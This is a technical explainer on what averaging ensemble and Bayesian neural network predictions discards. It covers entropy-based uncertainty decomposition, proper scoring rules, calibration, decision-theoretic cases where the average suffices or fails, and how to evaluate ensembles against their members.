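# Averaged predictions from ensembles and Bayesian models: what averaging discards and how to evaluate the full predictive distribution

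## What it means to average a set of predictions

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task and used together. A Bayesian neural network also provides a group of models. It has a probability distribution over its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), and each set of weights drawn from that distribution defines a separate network. In both cases, a single input, such as an X-ray image, yields one prediction from each model. Practitioners commonly average these predictions into one before reporting or scoring anything.

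### From one network to many predictions

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outcomes for an input. For a photograph that shows either a cat or a dog, a classifier might output (0.8, 0.2). For a numerical outcome such as tomorrow's temperature, the distribution is a curve over the possible values. A single network produces one distribution, which expresses uncertainty about the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) points out that this leaves no room for uncertainty about the distribution. An output of (0.5, 0.5) may mean that half of such photographs show cats and half show dogs, or that the training data contained no similar photographs.

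Training several networks is a simple way to show the difference. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the standard method, the deep ensemble, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained M networks, with five as the recommended default, each on the whole training set, and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the data. This is enough to make the members differ because neural network training has many local optima. Bagging, an older technique that gives each member its own random resample of the data, made their results worse; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. Deep ensembles are still used. The weather model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) combines four networks with independent starting weights.

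The Bayesian route begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights θ that stands for belief before any data. Bayes' theorem combines it with the training data D to give the posterior p(θ|D), which puts more probability on weights that explain the data well. The prediction for an input x is then an average over all possible weights:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that in practice, practitioners draw a finite number of weight vectors from the posterior, or more often from an approximation to it, run the network once with each, and average the outputs.

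After that step the two methods look alike, and *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice in treating each as a source of M equally weighted predictive distributions. The averages still represent different things. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe it, performs a soft selection of that model. An ensemble combines its members, which can help when none of them is true.

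### The averaging formula

Write p_m(y|x) for the probability that member m assigns to outcome y at input x. The averaged prediction is

p̄(y|x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y|x)

with the sum running over the M members. If three members give rain probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the averaged prediction is 0.6. The Bayesian literature knows the same object as the posterior predictive, or the Bayesian model average.

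For numerical outcomes, the formula averages curves. Suppose one member predicts a bell curve centred on 10 and another a bell curve centred on 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is a mixture with two humps and almost no probability near 15. For convenience, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single bell curve of the same mean and variance. Here, that curve has a standard deviation of about 5.1 and peaks at 15, where both members assign very little probability. An evaluator who reads that a regression ensemble "averages its predictions" therefore has to find out whether the software kept the mixture, replaced it with a single bell curve, or averaged only the members' central values.

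The averaging is point-wise, meaning that it happens separately at each input. Take two photographs of the same animal, and two members of which one is sure that both show a cat and the other is sure that both show a dog. The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for each photograph. It contains no trace of the fact that the two answers stand or fall together. (The word has a second meaning in this literature. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, describe an averaged prediction as point-wise because it is a single point in the space of probability vectors.)

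### Two ensembles with the same average

Averaging loses information even for one input, two members and two classes. In the first ensemble, both members output (0.5, 0.5). In the second, one member outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Both ensembles have the averaged prediction (0.5, 0.5). *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first ensemble to several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who make contradictory diagnoses. A patient would probably react differently to the two situations, although the average opinion is the same.

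Entropy quantifies the difference. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y). It is zero when one outcome has probability 1 and, for two classes, reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at (0.5, 0.5). We can compute the entropy of the averaged prediction, or compute each member's entropy and average those values.

| | Both members (0.5, 0.5) | Members (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
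| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Entropy of the average | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.693 | 0 |
| Difference (mutual information) | 0 | 0.693 |

The last row is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, which is how much learning which member is right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average. It would remove none of the uncertainty in the first ensemble, because the members agree, and all of it in the second. Most real cases fall in between. For example, members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) also average to (0.5, 0.5), with a mean entropy of 0.325 and a mutual information of 0.368.

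These quantities carry names. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty from randomness in the outcome, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The standard decomposition reads the entropy of the average as total uncertainty, the mean entropy of the members as its aleatoric part and the mutual information as its epistemic part:

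H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + mutual information

The terms of the decomposition may not measure the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty they are named for. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the decomposition to work by Yarin Gal and others in 2016 and 2017, which built on an earlier criterion for choosing what data to collect. They show that with finite data its terms only estimate the irreducible and reducible parts of the uncertainty, and that the estimates can be far off. In the second ensemble above, for example, if the outcome is really a fair coin toss, both confident members are wrong, and with more data both would move to (0.5, 0.5). All the uncertainty that the decomposition labelled epistemic would turn out to be aleatoric. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that, for Bayesian models, mutual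 information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. It is therefore safer to treat mutual information as a measure of spread, meaning how much the members' predictions differ at an input, and to test its link with missing knowledge.

### Scoring rules and calibration

To judge a predictive distribution an evaluator has only the outcome that occurred, never the true probabilities. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number, here a loss, so lower is better. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The two common examples are log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score, which sums over the classes the squared gap between the forecast probability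 and the result (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the rest). Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 brings an expected log loss of 0.611, while an overconfident 0.9 brings 0.765 and a timid 0.5 brings 0.693; the expected Brier scores are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.50. Compare a rule that charges one minus the probability given to the outcome. It looks reasonable, but the forecaster does best under it by claiming certainty, so it is improper. Log loss and the Brier score part ways on confident errors: log loss is infinite when the forecast gave the outcome no chance at all, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 2. (Some papers, including that of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so figures from different sources may not be comparable.)

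Entropy is the expected log loss of a forecaster who reports the true distribution, and Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier use this to build one decomposition of uncertainty for each proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, total uncertainty is 0.5 for both of the ensembles above, all of it aleatoric in the first and all of it epistemic in the second. With zero-one loss, which only counts whether the top class was correct, the epistemic part can be zero even when members differ. For example, it is zero for members at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), because both give the same class the higher probability.

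A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the event happens for 80% of the inputs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other value. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, described in *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026). Predictions are sorted into bins, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its observed frequency, weighted by the bin's share of the inputs. If a model assigns 0.8 to 100 inputs of which 70 turn out positive, and 0.3 to 300 inputs of which 90 do, the gaps are 0.1 and 0 and the error is 0.025. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since a model that gives every patient the average rate of a disease is calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another.

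These tools give the same result for both ensembles when applied to the averaged prediction. Both receive a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.5 whichever class occurs, and both are calibrated if half of such inputs belong to each class. Hoarau makes the general point that calibration checks the mean of the members' predictions, and that two sets of predictions with the same mean can have quite different variances.

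### The complaint, and what one could score instead

Several groups of researchers object to this loss of information, on somewhat different grounds. Manchingal and colleagues write that Bayesian model averaging "inadvertently smooths out predictive distributions" and so dilutes the uncertainty in the individual models. Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates this with 100 posterior samples for an image of an airplane from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Most samples favoured "automobile", one gave "airplane" a probability of about 0.34, and the averaged prediction was "automobile".

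The example is weaker than the general point it illustrates. Only one sample in a hundred leaned towards the right answer, and nobody could have picked it out without already knowing the label. A rule that followed a single dissenting sample would cause errors on other images. The word "dilutes" could also mislead. Mutual information is never negative, so the entropy of the average is never below the mean entropy of the members, and averaging does not make a prediction look more certain than its members typically are. Averaging does discard the information about how far the members disagreed.

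In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) give the example of a drawing that people might label a rabbit or a duck, where a network assigns each label a probability of 0.5. People may be evenly divided about the drawing, or the network may need more data, after which it would settle on one label. A system that acts on the prediction may need to know which explanation is right. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) argue that a broad class of decisions requires more than accurate predictions for each input on its own. They grant that such predictions suffice for some applications, though which ones is disputed.

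The critics want evaluators to score one of three richer objects. Osband and Wen favour the joint prediction, a single distribution over the outcomes at several inputs, rather than the marginal prediction for one input. Suppose two random people label the drawing. If both members of an ensemble output (0.5, 0.5), the joint prediction gives each of the four possible pairs of labels a probability of 0.25. If one member gives "rabbit" a probability of 1 and the other gives "duck" a probability of 1, the joint prediction gives 0.5 to two rabbits, 0.5 to two ducks and 0 to a mixed pair.

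A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over predictive distributions. For an ensemble, it is usually the list of the members' predictions, equally weighted, so it keeps everything the members output at that input. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, none of which is singled out as the right one. "Convex" means that the set also contains every mixture of its elements. If two members predict (1, 0) and (0, 1), their credal set contains every distribution over the two classes, and if both predict (0.5, 0.5), it contains only that distribution. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) builds such sets from the members of ordinary ensembles and Bayesian neural networks. A credal set also discards information, because it doesn't record how many members made each prediction. Ninety-nine members at (1, 0) and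 one at (0, 1) yield the same set as an even split, although the averages are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5).

All three objects can still be reduced to an average. The software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) keeps second-order distributions and credal sets as separate types of output. It classes reducing them to their mean as part of decision-making, alongside more cautious rules based on the worst case.

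## When the average is enough and when it is not

An evaluator should find out how the predictions will be used before choosing a score. The averaged prediction is all a doctor needs from the ensemble to choose one treatment for one patient under two conditions, either of which can fail. The doctor must want to minimize expected loss and must accept the equally weighted members as the best available account of the patient's chances.

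### One action and one outcome

Let L(a, y) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. Under member m's prediction, the expected loss of action a is Σ p_m(y) L(a, y), summed over the outcomes. Averaging that figure over the M members gives

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) L(a, y) = Σ_y [(1/M) Σ_m p_m(y)] L(a, y) = Σ_y p̄(y) L(a, y)

The loss L(a, y) does not depend on which member is right, so we can swap the order of the two sums, and the right-hand side is the expected loss under the averaged prediction. The equality holds for every action, so both calculations give the same best action. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, derives the same result for a Bayesian posterior over a model's parameters.

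Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs 1, leaving a sick patient untreated costs 9, and a correct decision costs nothing. For costs of this kind, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard rule: treat if the probability of disease exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, here 1/10. Three members disagree about a patient:

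| | Probability of disease | Expected loss if treated | Expected loss if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Member B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Member C | 0.35 | 0.65 | 3.15 |
| Mean of the three losses | | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.26 |

The last two rows both favour treatment. Three members that all predicted 0.14 would lead to the same decision with the same expected loss, so the spread doesn't matter to this doctor. A vote among the members would leave the patient untreated, because A and B each favour that. Voting on actions ignores how far C's prediction is above the threshold, while averaging the probabilities takes it into account, so an evaluator should check which method the software uses.

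The argument holds even when some outcomes are far worse than others. A user who regards a missed disease as a thousand times worse than a needless treatment can write 1,000 into L, and the order of the sums can still be swapped. The argument fails for criteria that are not expectations, such as expected shortfall, the standard measure of market risk in banking regulation. Expected shortfall is the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Suppose that fraction is one tenth and the only possible loss is 100. If two members both give that loss a probability of 0.1, the expected shortfall is 100 under each. If one member gives it 0.2 and the other 0, the expected shortfalls are 100 and 0, with a mean of 50, although the averaged prediction is still 0.1 and its expected shortfall is still 100. Averaging the members' shortfalls therefore makes the risk look smaller because the members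 disagree. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove that in general the mean of the members' expected shortfalls falls as beliefs become more dispersed. A bank that wants one figure from its ensemble should therefore average the predictions first and then compute the shortfall.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion from the user's side in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. They argue that for a rational user with no other information about the case, no probabilistic signal is more useful than the probability of each outcome given the evidence, since knowing it is equivalent to knowing the best action. In practice, the averaged prediction only approximates that probability. Simeone proves a weaker guarantee that requires only calibration. Acting on a calibrated prediction is, on average,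 the best policy among those that use only the prediction. A policy that also used the individual members' predictions might do better.

### Whether the members can improve the prediction

Manchingal's thesis concludes that averaging "may suppress informative outlier samples". In its airplane example, only one of 100 posterior samples gave the true class a substantial probability, and the averaged prediction was wrong. That sample's probability of 0.34 added only 0.0034 to the average. But only the label revealed which sample was informative, so the example doesn't show that a user could have done better. Testing that would require fixing a rule in advance for when to follow a dissenting sample, applying it to a whole test set, and comparing how many wrong predictions it corrected with how many correct ones it changed to wrong.

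Manchingal's second image shows an automobile. More of the samples favoured "truck", with "automobile" a close second, and the averaged prediction was "truck". If support was that evenly divided, the averaged probabilities should show it too. The information is lost when somebody reports only the top class, which is a separate step from averaging. The two images show that a reader of the average cannot tell whether any sample favoured a different class. Whether that is worth knowing depends on how often such disagreement accompanies error, and two images chosen because the average was wrong are not enough to estimate that.

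Hoarau offers a condition under which it would not be worth knowing, at least for predicting the label. The definition covers yes-or-no outcomes. Write Π(x) for the second-order distribution at input x, which for an ensemble is the list of its members' probabilities. Now collect all the inputs at which the model produces one particular distribution Ψ. The model is epistemically calibrated if, in every such group, the event happens with a frequency equal to the mean of Ψ:

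P(Y = 1 | Π(X) = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Ordinary calibration is easier to satisfy than epistemic calibration because it groups inputs by their mean prediction alone. For example, a two-member ensemble might give each of 1,000 inputs an averaged prediction of 0.7. For 500 of them, both members predict 0.7, and 400 turn out positive. For the other 500, the members predict 0.5 and 0.9, and 300 turn out positive. The overall frequency is 0.7, so ordinary calibration holds, but the frequencies in the two groups are 0.8 and 0.6, so epistemic calibration fails. Using the spread between members to predict 0.8 for the first group and 0.6 for the second would cut the expected log loss from 0.611 to 0.587.

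Hoarau proves that under epistemic calibration, the spread adds no information about the label once the mean is known. This result, which Hoarau calls an impossibility theorem, follows almost directly from the definition. If the frequency in every group equals the group's mean, then two groups with the same mean and different spreads must have the same frequency. By itself, the theorem therefore can't show that averaging is harmless for any actual model, because the model may not be epistemically calibrated.

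The condition is severe if read strictly. A network with continuous outputs will rarely produce exactly the same list of probabilities for two different inputs. If it never does, each group contains a single input, and the condition holds only if the averaged prediction equals the true probability everywhere. Any workable check has to group similar lists together, as Hoarau's Expected Epistemic Calibration Error does. In Hoarau's experiments, the result depended heavily on how well the model suited the data. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, came close to the condition on simulated data where a straight boundary was correct. On CIFAR-10, recast as ten yes-or-no tasks, only random forests did worse among the methods to which the measure properly applies.

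An evaluator can use held-out labels to test whether, for a particular model, adding the spread to the mean improves the prediction of the label. The evaluator splits the held-out data in two and fits two small models on the first half. One predicts the label from the averaged probability alone, and the other also uses a measure of spread, such as the variance of the members' probabilities. The evaluator then compares their log losses on the second half.

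The comparison can mislead if either model is too restricted. The model without the spread must be able to correct any miscalibration in the average. Otherwise, the spread may appear useful only because it corrects an overconfident mean. The model with the spread must be able to pull probabilities towards the middle, because disagreement is more likely to mean that 0.95 should be 0.85 and 0.05 should be 0.15 than that both should rise. A simple additive term would shift both in the same direction. The test is also worth repeating on data from another source, such as a second hospital, because a spread that adds nothing on familiar images may still help on unfamiliar ones.

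If there is no gain, the average is probably enough for single decisions on data of that kind, although another measure of spread might still improve the predictions. If there is a gain, the members' individual predictions help produce a better probability, but the doctor doesn't need to see them. The better of the two small models still outputs one probability per input, and the doctor can act on it exactly as before.

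### Payoffs that depend on several outcomes

A hospital has one ventilator and two patients, and the averaged prediction gives each patient a probability of 0.5 of needing it. Renting a second machine costs 1, and a shortage costs 3. If both members of the ensemble say 0.5 for both patients, and the outcomes are independent under each member, the chance that both patients need the ventilator is 0.25. The expected cost of a shortage is 0.75, so the hospital should not rent. If one member is certain that both patients will need it and the other is certain that neither will, the chance is 0.5, the expected cost is 1.5, and the hospital should rent. The averaged predictions for the two patients are identical in the two cases. (Wen and colleagues make a similar point about choosing several films for one viewer.)

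The failure comes from averaging at each input separately. The correct figure comes from multiplying within each member first and averaging afterwards:

p̄(y₁, y₂) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y₁|x₁) p_m(y₂|x₂)

This joint prediction is also an average over the members, so the argument from linearity applies with (y₁, y₂) in place of y. The hospital needs to know how the two outcomes are related, and once it has the joint prediction, it no longer needs the members' separate predictions.

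Many decisions about large numbers of inputs need only the averaged prediction for each input. Schneider and colleagues analyse top-k selection, in which a recommender system picks k items from a large pool and earns the same reward for each good one. The expected number of good items on a list is the sum of their separate probabilities, however the outcomes are related, so the best policy is to take the k items with the highest averaged predictions. This holds even though whether an item makes the list depends on all the other items' probabilities. An evaluator should look for payoffs that do not add up over outcomes, such as a shortage that arises only if two things happen together or a reward for at least one success, because averages may not be enough in those cases.

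### The option to find out more

So far the user has had to act at once. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who can also put off the diagnosis to gather more evidence, which adds a penalty to the final loss. To decide whether to wait, the doctor needs to know how much the evidence is expected to reduce the loss.

Bickford Smith and colleagues build their account of uncertainty on this question. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* they start from a decision and its loss function, and define the uncertainty in a prediction as the expected loss of the best action under that prediction:

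h(p) = min over a of Σ p(y) L(a, y)

When the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. When the action is to report a distribution and the loss is log loss, h is the entropy. For the doctor in the table above, h is 0.86, the expected loss of treating. The loss determines the measure of uncertainty, so two users with different losses may have good reason to measure the same ensemble's uncertainty differently. The value of new information is the expected fall in h. Hofman and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty in much the same way, as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true distribution.

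The two earlier ensembles both average to (0.5, 0.5), but they differ in how much a user gains by learning which member is right. If the task is to name the class, with one point for a correct answer, the user's expected score is initially 0.5 with either ensemble. Learning which member is right leaves it at 0.5 if both members predict (0.5, 0.5), but raises it to 1 if they predict (1, 0) and (0, 1). The averaged prediction does not distinguish these cases.

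The same calculation works for the patient. If A or B were known to be right, the doctor would withhold treatment, with an expected loss of 0.18 or 0.45. If C were known to be right, the doctor would treat, with an expected loss of 0.65. The mean of these losses is about 0.43, compared with 0.86 for acting now, so learning which member is right would reduce the expected loss by about 0.43. If all three members gave 0.14, the reduction would be zero. These figures are upper limits on the value of a real investigation, which cannot identify the right member with certainty. When members disagree but all imply the same action, learning which is right has no value because it will not change what the user does.

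The average is enough to value any test whose result depends only on the outcome. A biopsy that reveals whether this patient has the disease is worth the same however much the members disagree, because the doctor then knows the outcome and no longer needs a prediction. In the two-ensemble example, learning the true class directly is worth 0.5 correct answers in both cases. The members' individual predictions are needed to value information about the model, such as labels for similar cases or a specialist's view of which member handles this kind of image well.

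The average is also not enough when the user has information the model lacked. Hullman and colleagues warn that a calibrated probability can mislead an expert in this position, and that the best signal combines the model's information with the expert's. Suppose a two-member ensemble gives a photograph of a skin lesion an average probability of 0.5 of melanoma, and the doctor remembers a nearly identical photograph that turned out to be melanoma. If both members give 0.5 for both photographs, the memory should not change the doctor's probability. If one member gives 1 for both photographs and the other gives 0 for both, the memory should raise it to 1. The average is 0.5 in either case, so the doctor cannot work out the right adjustment from it.

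Experiments support using the members in this way. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which inputs people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that choosing inputs by mutual information, which requires the members' separate predictions, led to better predictive performance than choosing by the entropy of the averaged prediction. The two-ensemble example would lead us to expect this, since its two averages have the same entropy. They trace errors in estimating the value of new data to the model's having to simulate that data itself, which it may do badly when it has little training data. In their test cases, mutual information tracked the short-run gain in knowledge about the parameters more closely than it tracked the eventual fall in predictive uncertainty, and they suggest that this is why it works for choosing the next few labels.

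### Users who object to disagreement itself

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because a probability below one half would make black the better bet there. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. An ensemble resembles the first urn when its members all predict (0.5, 0.5) and the second when their predictions conflict.

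Van Oosten and Wang summarise the two best-known models of such preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule (1989) takes a set of plausible distributions and rates each action by its lowest expected payoff over the set. The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) keeps the weights on the distributions. It applies a function that penalises low values to the expected payoff under each distribution, then averages the results using those weights. If the function is linear, the model reduces to expected payoff under the averaged prediction.

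Suppose the user of the cat-and-dog classifier may either name a class, for one point if correct, or pass the image to a colleague for a sure 0.4 points. The table shows what each rule says naming "cat" is worth, with a square root as the curve in the smooth model:

| Rule | Both members (0.5, 0.5) | Members (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff under the average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maxmin | 0.5 | 0 |
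| Smooth model | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the left-hand column, naming the class is better than taking the sure 0.4 under every rule. In the right-hand column, naming it is still better under the averaged prediction, but passing the image on is better under the other two rules. A user who follows either of those two rules needs the members' individual predictions, or at least the set they span.

Defenders of expected utility reply that such a user is making a mistake. If the averaged prediction is calibrated, the cautious user gives up about 100 points over 1,000 images of the second kind. Fear of bad outcomes does not justify the caution, because L already accounts for it. The maxmin rule also lets one eccentric member override the rest. If 99 members predict (1, 0) and one predicts (0, 1), the rule gives "cat" a value of zero. The maxmin user can do better than passing by tossing a coin between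 "cat" and "dog", which secures an expected 0.5 points whichever member is right. Simeone observes that worst-case rules can favour randomised actions of this sort, which conflicts with the wish for a system that behaves the same way in the same circumstances, and few hospitals would accept it.

Van Oosten and Wang's proposal addresses the objection about the eccentric member. It lets the weights on the members vary within limits that reflect the user's aversion to ambiguity, then takes the worst of the resulting averages. If no member may count for more than double its original weight, the worst case for "cat" in the example with 99 members against one is 0.98 instead of zero. If the weights cannot vary, the rule gives the plain average. As data accumulate and the posterior settles on one model, the set of possible averages shrinks and the user's aversion to ambiguity stops affecting the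 decision.

The objection about lost points is harder to answer on familiar data, where someone can check that the average is calibrated. On unfamiliar inputs nobody has checked, and a guarantee may be worth more than a good average. Simeone shows that if a credal set contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 95%, then with at least that probability the chosen action will do no worse, in expectation, than its worst-case value over the set. An estimate based only on observed frequencies is too optimistic about half the time. The guarantee holds only if the set has the stated coverage. For a yes-or-no outcome observed 100 times under identical conditions, Simeone's formula gives a set that extends about 0.15 on either side of the observed frequency. But images and patients do not recur under identical conditions, and the range spanned by five networks has no comparable guarantee.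 An evaluator whose users want protection against the worst case should therefore ask for both the set and evidence that it contains the true distribution.

### Errors that all the members share

Suppose that three members predict a patient's probability of disease as 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. The true probability is 0.3, and the members are wrong because the training data contained hardly any patients of this kind. With the costs used earlier, withholding treatment has the lower expected loss under each prediction and under their average. Under the true probability, its expected loss is 2.7, compared with 0.7 for treating. Keeping the predictions separate would not have helped, because they are close to each other but far from the truth. Their variance is 0.0006, while the squared gap between their mean and the true probability is 0.0625, so the variance accounts for only about 1% of the members'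 average squared error.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general defect of methods that use second-order distributions to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Bias, meaning error that the members share, makes these methods understate epistemic uncertainty and overstate aleatoric uncertainty. For example, straight lines fitted to data that follow a curve all miss the curve in the same places, so they agree with one another, and a model that estimates noise from the misfit will count the error as randomness in the outcome. Jiménez and colleagues add that each method captures only some of the sources of variation. The members of a deep ensemble, for instance, all learn from the same sample, so their spread does not reflect how much the predictions might have differed with another sample.

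This limits what critics of averaging can claim. Disagreement among the members is evidence that at least some of them are wrong, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Hoarau's condition does not solve this problem because it concerns frequencies over groups of inputs. A model can satisfy it even if its predictions are too high for some patients in a group and too low for others. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that evaluation needs an outside reference. For the patient above, that reference would be recorded outcomes from similar patients, which would reveal the error in the averaged prediction as readily as errors in the members' predictions.

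## Scoring averaged class probabilities against their members

The simplest outside reference is one recorded class label per input. Log loss uses only the probability assigned to that class, but an ensemble of M members gives M such probabilities. An evaluator can score the averaged prediction, or score each member and take the mean, which gives the expected loss of a user who picks a member at random. A third option is to use a rule that turns all the members' predictions into one distribution, and score that distribution. Only the third option can show that averaging discards information about the label, and only if the rule has a lower loss than the best achievable from the average alone.

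### What to hold equal

Both sides of the comparison should use the same trained networks. Otherwise, a difference in score may come from training rather than from how the predictions were processed afterwards.

The number of members matters too, because an average of many networks usually scores better than an average of a few. Formulas can correct for this in numerical forecasts. Heiss and colleagues scored ensembles of 5 and 50 fine-tuned language models on text classification tasks. On the small version of a task called News, the log loss of the plain average fell from 0.232 with 5 members to 0.197 with 50. Their method, JUCAL, uses the members' predictions separately and reached 0.190 with 50 members. If JUCAL with 50 members were compared to an average of 5, most of its apparent gain would therefore come from the extra networks.

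If one side can fit a correction to held-out labels, the other side should be able to fit one to the same labels. The usual correction is temperature scaling. It divides a network's logits, the raw scores z_k that the network converts into probabilities, by a number T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 makes them less equal. The evaluator picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. On the small version of DBpedia, another of the tasks, the plain average of 5 members had a log loss of 0.0432, and JUCAL, which uses the members separately, had 0.0326. Applying a single temperature to the average reduced the log loss to 0.0341, achieving about 86% of JUCAL's improvement.

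No member should have trained on the held-out data. Some developers hold out a different portion for each member, so that the members together train on all the data. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) point out that the whole ensemble then can't be evaluated directly, because each held-out input was used to train some of its members. As a compromise, they let the held-out portions partly overlap.

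The evaluator should then subtract one method's loss from the other's at each input and compute the mean and standard error of these paired differences. Hard inputs raise both losses, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. If the two methods' losses each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95 over 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.003 with pairing and 0.014 without it. A true difference of 0.01 would then be clearly distinguishable from zero only with pairing.

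This standard error reflects the choice of test inputs and treats the networks as fixed. To learn whether the result would hold after retraining, the evaluator has to train several ensembles from new random seeds and measure how much the paired difference varies among them. Drawing different subsets from one pool of networks takes less compute, but the subsets share members, so the difference will vary too little. Heiss and colleagues report intervals and paired tests over five random divisions of the labelled texts into validation and test data. They used the same fine-tuned models each time, so their intervals leave out the variation from retraining.

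### What to store, and what distillation loses

For each input, the evaluator should store every member's probability for every class. With five members, 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, that is 250 million numbers, or about one gigabyte. Storing logits or log probabilities is safer, because a probability rounded to zero gives an infinite log loss if that class occurs.

The members should appear in the same order for every input. The order doesn't affect the averaged prediction, but computing a joint prediction requires knowing which numbers came from which network. Some Bayesian methods draw new weights for each prediction. With these methods, the evaluator should fix a set of draws first and use it for all the inputs.

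Sometimes the members are no longer available. Running M networks takes a lot of compute, so developers often use distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate the ensemble. The student usually learns to match the averaged prediction. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) notes that such a student can estimate only total uncertainty, because it never learned how far the members differed. For example, the two ensembles that average to (0.5, 0.5) would give it the same target.

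Malinin (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, trained the student to output a distribution over predictive distributions instead. On CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images, this student nearly matched the ensemble's classification performance, and it detected misclassified images and unfamiliar inputs better than a student trained on the average. However, according to *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021), training converges poorly with many classes unless the developer first replaces the members' predictions with a smooth distribution that has the same statistics. The method also gains nothing if the members hardly differ. And because the student describes the spread at each input separately, it does not preserve the dependence between predictions at different inputs, which joint predictions need.

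For some purposes, a student only needs to learn the ensemble's average. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) distils only the average because its goal is calibration, which depends on the total uncertainty and not on how it divides into parts. This fits the earlier result that the average is enough for choosing one action about one outcome. It is less certain that a small network can imitate the average well, and *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) states that it does so poorly. An evaluator can check by comparing the student's log loss with the ensemble's on the same inputs.

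### Why the average never scores worse than the members' mean

Suppose that three members give the class that occurred probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1:

| | Probability of the true class | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Member B | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| Member C | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Mean of the three losses | | 0.973 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.533 | 0.629 |

The averaged prediction has a lower log loss than the members' mean loss because log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. Member C alone contributes 0.768 to the mean loss of 0.973. When we average the probabilities first, C's low probability can at most remove C's one-third share of the total.

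This happens for any set of predictions. The function −ln p is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For a convex function, Jensen's inequality states that the function's value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Applied to the probabilities that the members give to the true class y, it yields

−ln [(1/M) Σ p_m(y)] ≤ (1/M) Σ [−ln p_m(y)]

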